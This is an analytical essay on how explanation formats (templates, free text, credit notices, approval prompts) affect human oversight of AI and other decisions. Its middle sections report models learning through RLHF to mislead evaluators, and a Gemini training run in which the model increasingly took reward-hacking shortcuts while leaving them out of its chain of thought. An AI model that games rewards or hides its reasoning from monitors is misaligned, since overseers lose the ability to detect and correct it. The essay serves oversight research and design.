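A second analyst who changed only the applicant's district and ran the model again could also expose the bias.

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, come closest to comparing deceptive prose with a deceptive template. Fifty people chose a route on a map that showed the travel time for each option. They then saw a recommendation from an invented AI agent and could choose again. The agents promoted a route that benefited someone else, such as a shop owner who wanted more passing traffic.

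| How the agent presented its recommendation | Share of cases in which people changed route |
|---|---|
| Long text with true but uninformative detail | Over 43% |
| Comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% |
| General statistics | 15% |
| Flattery | 18% |
| Standard table ranking the routes by speed | 10.7% |

Masters and colleagues tested the table afterwards to check design guidelines drawn from their other results. The table changed the fewest minds, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The table contained no explicit explanation, and it ranked the routes by travel time, the one fact that mattered, so people could see that the recommendation was poor. Prose that listed the same times in order might have changed just as few minds.

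No published experiment appears to have tested the same misleading content on people in both a template and free text, so the claim that templates better resist manipulation rests on indirect evidence.

Among the prose agents, flattery, which a fixed template rules out, worked much less well than excessive detail or a selective comparison. A template could still list 30 inputs when only two matter, or have a field that compares an applicant only with people the bank approved. Every statement in the long text was true, so checking its facts would not have protected anyone.

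People also preferred the agents that misled them most. When asked which agent they would install in their car, 40% chose the one with the long text and 38% the one with the selective comparison, while only 4% chose the one that flattered them.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that when people based their trust on the explanation, they trusted wrong and correct answers about equally (4.53 and 4.59 out of 7). In its trust ratings, too, flattery did no better than a neutral tone, and plain and visual layouts did about equally well in most subjects.

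If this holds more widely, fixed wording removes only the less dangerous ways of misleading people. The choice of what to include matters more, and in a template the designer makes that choice. An organization worried about manipulation would therefore want someone other than the designer to review the fields.

### Training can mislead without a deceiver

A model's explanations can become misleading even if nobody intends to deceive. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Suppose raters approve a wrong answer 30% of the time when its explanation is plain and 60% of the time when it is polished. Training would then reward the polished version more often, so the model would learn to produce more of it, even though the raters wanted correct answers.

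*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provided early evidence that training with an imperfect reward can teach models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answer is wrong. The researchers then tried a perfect reward, which models earned only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test.

With the perfect reward, the models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Because this reward ignored the explanations, they were generally unconvincing, and people often marked answers as "unsure". These explanations didn't help people recognize a correct answer, while those produced with the other reward were too persuasive. A better reward might measure whether an explanation leads readers to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

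Training can also remove information from a model's chain of thought. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, an account of Google's safety work on one of its recent models. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Taking such shortcuts, often called reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem.

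Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we assume that the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the signs of them did, we can roughly estimate what this would mean for an overseer who reads the reasoning to look for shortcuts.

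| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The model would be taking more shortcuts, and the number of hidden ones would have quadrupled, but the overseer would find 10% fewer and might conclude that the model had improved.

Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe the reasoning of the released Gemini 4 Argon. In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, which is some evidence that the penalty caused the change. Cheng also reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. A model that is better at this could more easily leave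 mentions of shortcuts out of its reasoning.

A form that the model fills in would have the same weakness. If its designer added the field "Shortcuts taken" and training penalized any entry there, the model could learn to write "None". A template filled in by a program could instead list facts from outside the model's text, such as which test files the model opened or changed. Training the model to write differently would not change those entries, though the model might learn to take shortcuts that the template doesn't record.

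Template designers can also recreate the problem by hand. If a bank tries several versions of its template and keeps the one that leads officers to approve recommendations fastest, it may end up with the version that gives them the least reason to object. But each revision takes people time and leaves a record, so someone can see which lines the designers removed and ask why.

### Persuasion in conversation

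Current models can be very persuasive when somebody asks them to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, AI systems changed people's views on British policy questions through text conversations more than world-class debaters and professional canvassers did. In the fourth, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

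These results don't show how often a written rationale would mislead an overseer. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and included six exchanges, so the AI could answer each doubt as it came up. A written rationale is finished before the overseer can raise any doubts. The models were also instructed to persuade, whereas developers normally ask for a rationale that explains. Finally, a loan officer can look up whether an applicant missed a payment, but policy questions have no definitive answers to check.

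In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, persuasive wording did not clearly make written rationales more effective, which supports this distinction. But an older model wrote those rationales, and a current one might do better.

The reasons the AI was persuasive in conversation are still relevant to the choice of format. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the debaters extra coaching, including practice against the AI, but the AI still moved people's views 4.1 points further than they did on a 100-point scale. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' earlier message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. They changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

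The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (correlation of 0.05).

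Tone again seemed to matter less. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and differences in emphatic language did not explain its advantage.

This suggests that a template's limited number of fields may protect overseers more than its neutral wording does. An officer who reads three lines about an applicant has three claims to check, and there are fewer other claims to make a false one look credible. A designer could get some of the same benefit in free text by limiting the number of claims. A word limit would be less strict, because a short paragraph can contain many claims. Nobody has tested this directly with overseers, and the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so persuasive conversations may have differed in other ways.

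Giving overseers a chat window would make their situation more like these experiments. In the loan study by He and colleagues, correct resistance was lowest among people who could question a language-model assistant, even though the assistant had not been instructed to persuade them. An officer who types "Why does the district matter?" may get the fact she needs, but the model's answer could also talk her out of a justified doubt.

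## Standard forms in long use: credit notices, radiology reports and software prompts

Most participants in the experiments so far used a format for an hour or less. Banks, hospitals and software companies have used standard forms for years, and their experience shows two problems that a short experiment can miss. A fixed form may have no place for an unusual case, and people may stop paying attention to a form they see every day.

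### How a credit score becomes a list of reasons

When a US lender refuses credit, it must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. The notice is for the applicant, who wants to know what to correct, not for an officer who has to check the model. But the lender has to choose which reasons to include, and anyone who designs a template for overseers has to make the same choice.

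The lender first works out how much each input hurt the application. It groups related inputs, picks the groups that hurt it most, and prints a standard phrase, called a reason code, for each. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that many lenders group inputs to keep details of their models secret and to make the notices easier to understand. For example, separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late can all become "delinquency".

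The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, says in its official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. To check the decision, an overseer would also need to know the actual length and whether it was considered too short or too long.

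How much an input hurt depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The commentary accepts a comparison with people who only just passed, and also a comparison with all applicants. Suppose a bank awards points for three factors (the figures are invented):

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 45 |
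| Loan amount | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | 33 |

The bank could print either payment history or the loan amount as the top reason, depending on whom it compares the applicant with. The applicant falls furthest short on payment history when compared with people who barely passed (15 points, against 10 for the loan amount), but on the loan amount when compared with everyone (30 points, against 25 for payment history).

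The same thing happened in a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026). One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the main reason for the low score was the delinquency. When the comparison was with those who had more similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, the main reason became the applicant's use of revolving credit, although neither the applicant's record nor the model had changed.

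A second difficulty arises when two factors hurt an applicant only in combination. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes using a method related to SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved applicant among the factors. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of how this can affect a notice with room for two reasons. A short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so the notice lists only delinquency and inquiries and omits the combination that raised the score most.

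The method averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. In the interacting pair, the factor that comes first adds nothing and the other adds 4, so each averages 2. The notice therefore names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the credit-use figure in the file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

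Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve can miss factors that act together. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, if a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would get any blame. A template for overseers could have a separate line for combinations of factors. The credit notice's limit of about four reasons suits an applicant better than an officer looking for an error.

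The quality of the underlying calculation also matters, and readers can't judge it from a reason code, which looks the same whichever tool chose it. FinRegLab tested tools from seven vendors, along with some open-source ones, on four credit-card models. Changing the inputs that the best tools identified moved the prediction more than changing random or closely related inputs. With the weakest tools, the prediction sometimes moved in an unexpected direction. The gap between the best and weakest tools tended to be widest for complex models.

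### When no reason on the form fits

The most detailed sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons, such as "Length of employment" and "Bankruptcy", followed by "Other, specify". A clerk can complete it in seconds, but a lender whose model uses an unusual factor may be tempted to tick the closest listed reason.

The appendix says this doesn't satisfy the law. If a lender considers only references from banks, it must write "insufficient bank references" on the form, not the broader "insufficient credit references". It can add the missing reason to the list or use the "other" line.

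The CFPB applied this rule to AI in two policy statements. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders who use complex algorithms still have to give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the sample forms. It argued that if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender used the profession to predict future income. Similarly, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

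The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. But the circulars only interpreted the rules, and the rule against ticking the nearest reason remains in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the regulation checked for updates on 24 August 2026. The CFPB amended the regulation in July 2026, but the three changes listed in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, don't concern the reasons in refusal notices.

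The objection to giving the nearest reason instead of the actual one also applies to an overseer's template. Suppose the bank's model starts using the applicant's profession, but the template has only an "Income" line to report it under. An officer who reads "Income lowered the estimate by 12 points" would check the payslip, find it correct and approve the refusal without checking the applicant's recorded profession.

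An "Other" line solves this only if somebody fills it in specifically. It also brings back some free text, along with its risks if a language model writes it. A safer version would have code print the name and value of any input that has no line of its own, however odd the input looks. The commentary similarly requires a lender to disclose "age of automobile" if that was a main reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit.

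### Structured radiology reports

Radiologists have traditionally dictated their findings as free prose. A structured report instead gives them fixed headings, often one for each organ, and sometimes a choice of standard answers. Because a person fills it in, it is closer to a form that a model fills in than to a template that a program fills in.

Headings can make reports more complete. Brook and colleagues (2015), in *Structured Reporting of Multiphasic CT for Pancreatic Cancer*, checked reports for 12 features that matter when surgeons decide whether they can remove a tumour. Structured reports covered about 11 of them on average and free-text reports about 7. The researchers compared existing reports rather than assigning formats at random, but the result is believable because a heading is a direct reminder to cover a feature.

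Readers also tend to like structured reports. In *Improving Communication of Diagnostic Radiology Findings through Structured Reporting*, Schwartz and colleagues (2011) asked doctors at a cancer centre to rate reports of body scans out of 10. Structured reports scored 8.33 for content and 8.25 for clarity, compared with 7.61 and 7.45 for conventional ones.

Sistrom and Honeyman-Buck (2005), in *Free Text versus Structured Format*, tested understanding by having 16 senior medical students answer questions about reports in both formats. The students were about as accurate and as fast with either. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it does not support the idea that headings alone make a report easier to understand.

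A form can make reports worse. In *Cohort Study of Structured Reporting Compared with Conventional Dictation*, Johnson and colleagues (2009) followed trainee radiologists reporting on brain scans. All of them dictated at first, and then one group switched to commercial structured-reporting software. That group's reports became less accurate and less complete than those of the trainees who kept dictating. The trainees complained that the software was slow and restricted what they could say.

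The pancreatic cancer study used a very different form, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. Its form had twelve features chosen for one surgical decision, a short list that fits nearly every case. A general program makes the radiologist look away from the scan to search through menus for the right entry. The trainees were also new to the software, so some of the harm might have faded with practice.

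In AI oversight, a template's headings can make a language model cover topics it would otherwise skip, if the designer knows which topics matter. The headings may not help the overseer understand what the model writes under them.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, a process called habituation. The best evidence comes from computer security, because software shows people the same warnings for years.

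*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that followed people for longer than most research does. The first used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In the second, people installed apps on their own mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings substantially less often as the weeks went by.

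Some participants saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. In the laboratory, this greatly reduced the loss of attention, and in the field, people still heeded the warnings at a high rate after three weeks. Researchers have tested few other remedies for inattention outside the laboratory over several weeks. Unlike the hard-to-read fonts that failed in the psychology experiments, these warnings can look new each time and still be easy to read.

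A changing layout would make it harder for a loan officer to compare refusals line by line, though. A designer could keep the lines in place and vary only the part that needs attention, for example by moving or recolouring an alert about an unusual value. But if the colour changes at random, the officer can't use it to identify risky cases.

A fixed warning can keep its effect for a long time, particularly if it is rarely a false alarm. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that the Chrome and Firefox browsers had shown to real users. People clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. The two browsers have different users, so design may not explain the whole gap.

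### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents have made habituation an everyday problem in AI oversight. Before the agent runs a command, its software often inserts the command into a template with one blank and asks the user to approve or refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed these designs and found that most prompts in real products show the raw command on a single line.

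Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99%. Someone who refused 30 at random would approve 97% and would probably catch none of the 10. Telling the two apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

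Anthropic reports an experiment that does this. An outside company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the test was about. An automated check, which uses an AI model to screen commands, judged the same ones. The published figures imply the following split:

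| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. The testers would have added little as a second check, since they refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that got past the automated one (middle column).

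The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. That fits habituation, although people who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed in other ways, such as how fast they worked. But habituation can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and a design that prevented habituation completely would still leave most of those commands unnoticed.

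The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check works. But even if real users did three times as well as the testers, they would miss more than half.

One reason may be that people can't tell much about a command's effects from reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what would happen. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for instance, but it runs whatever code the file contains. A template that shows only the command is accurate, but the overseer also needs to know what that code will do.

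In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions had gone through without a prompt, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Prompts can't mislead users who have turned them off, but those users also can't use them to catch problems.

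Growing trust does not explain all of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some users who approve fewer actions by hand are still watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

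### Fewer prompts and better ones

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work. A plan is closer to a free-form explanation and a command prompt is a template, but this comparison doesn't show that free text works better, because the two differ in other ways. Plans appear far less often and cover the whole task, and a user may reject one just to ask for a different approach. The figures fit the idea that people look harder at a few important decisions than at hundreds of small ones, but they don't come from an experiment that assigned users to one or the other.

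An agent can show fewer prompts by asking people to approve a plan instead of every step. As with agents' action traces, the weakness is that the agent may carry out a sensible plan badly.

Standing rules, such as "always allow this program", also reduce prompts, but they bring back the problem of poor fit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. For example, a user who allows all Python commands because the first ten were harmless has also allowed any harmful ones that follow.

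The third option is to let an automated check handle routine cases and bring in a person for the rest. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The check performed far better than people in the experiment, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands it would have blocked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) also objects that users may have little or no control over how such a check makes its decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes.

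*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests improving the prompt itself by showing whether the user could undo the action. Code could fill in some of that information, for example "Deletes 214 files. No backup found." This would make the template longer, but the extra line describes the consequence, which the user has to judge. Testing is needed to find out whether people would still read it after fifty prompts.

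Poor fit and inattention also make each other worse. An "Other" line helps with an unusual loan application only if the officer is still reading closely enough to notice it, and an officer who has approved a hundred ordinary refusals may not be. The bank could use code to flag applications that fit the form badly, such as those where the printed reasons account for too little of the total attribution, and send only these for a slower review with the full file. The officer would then see fewer cases and have a reason to read each one closely.
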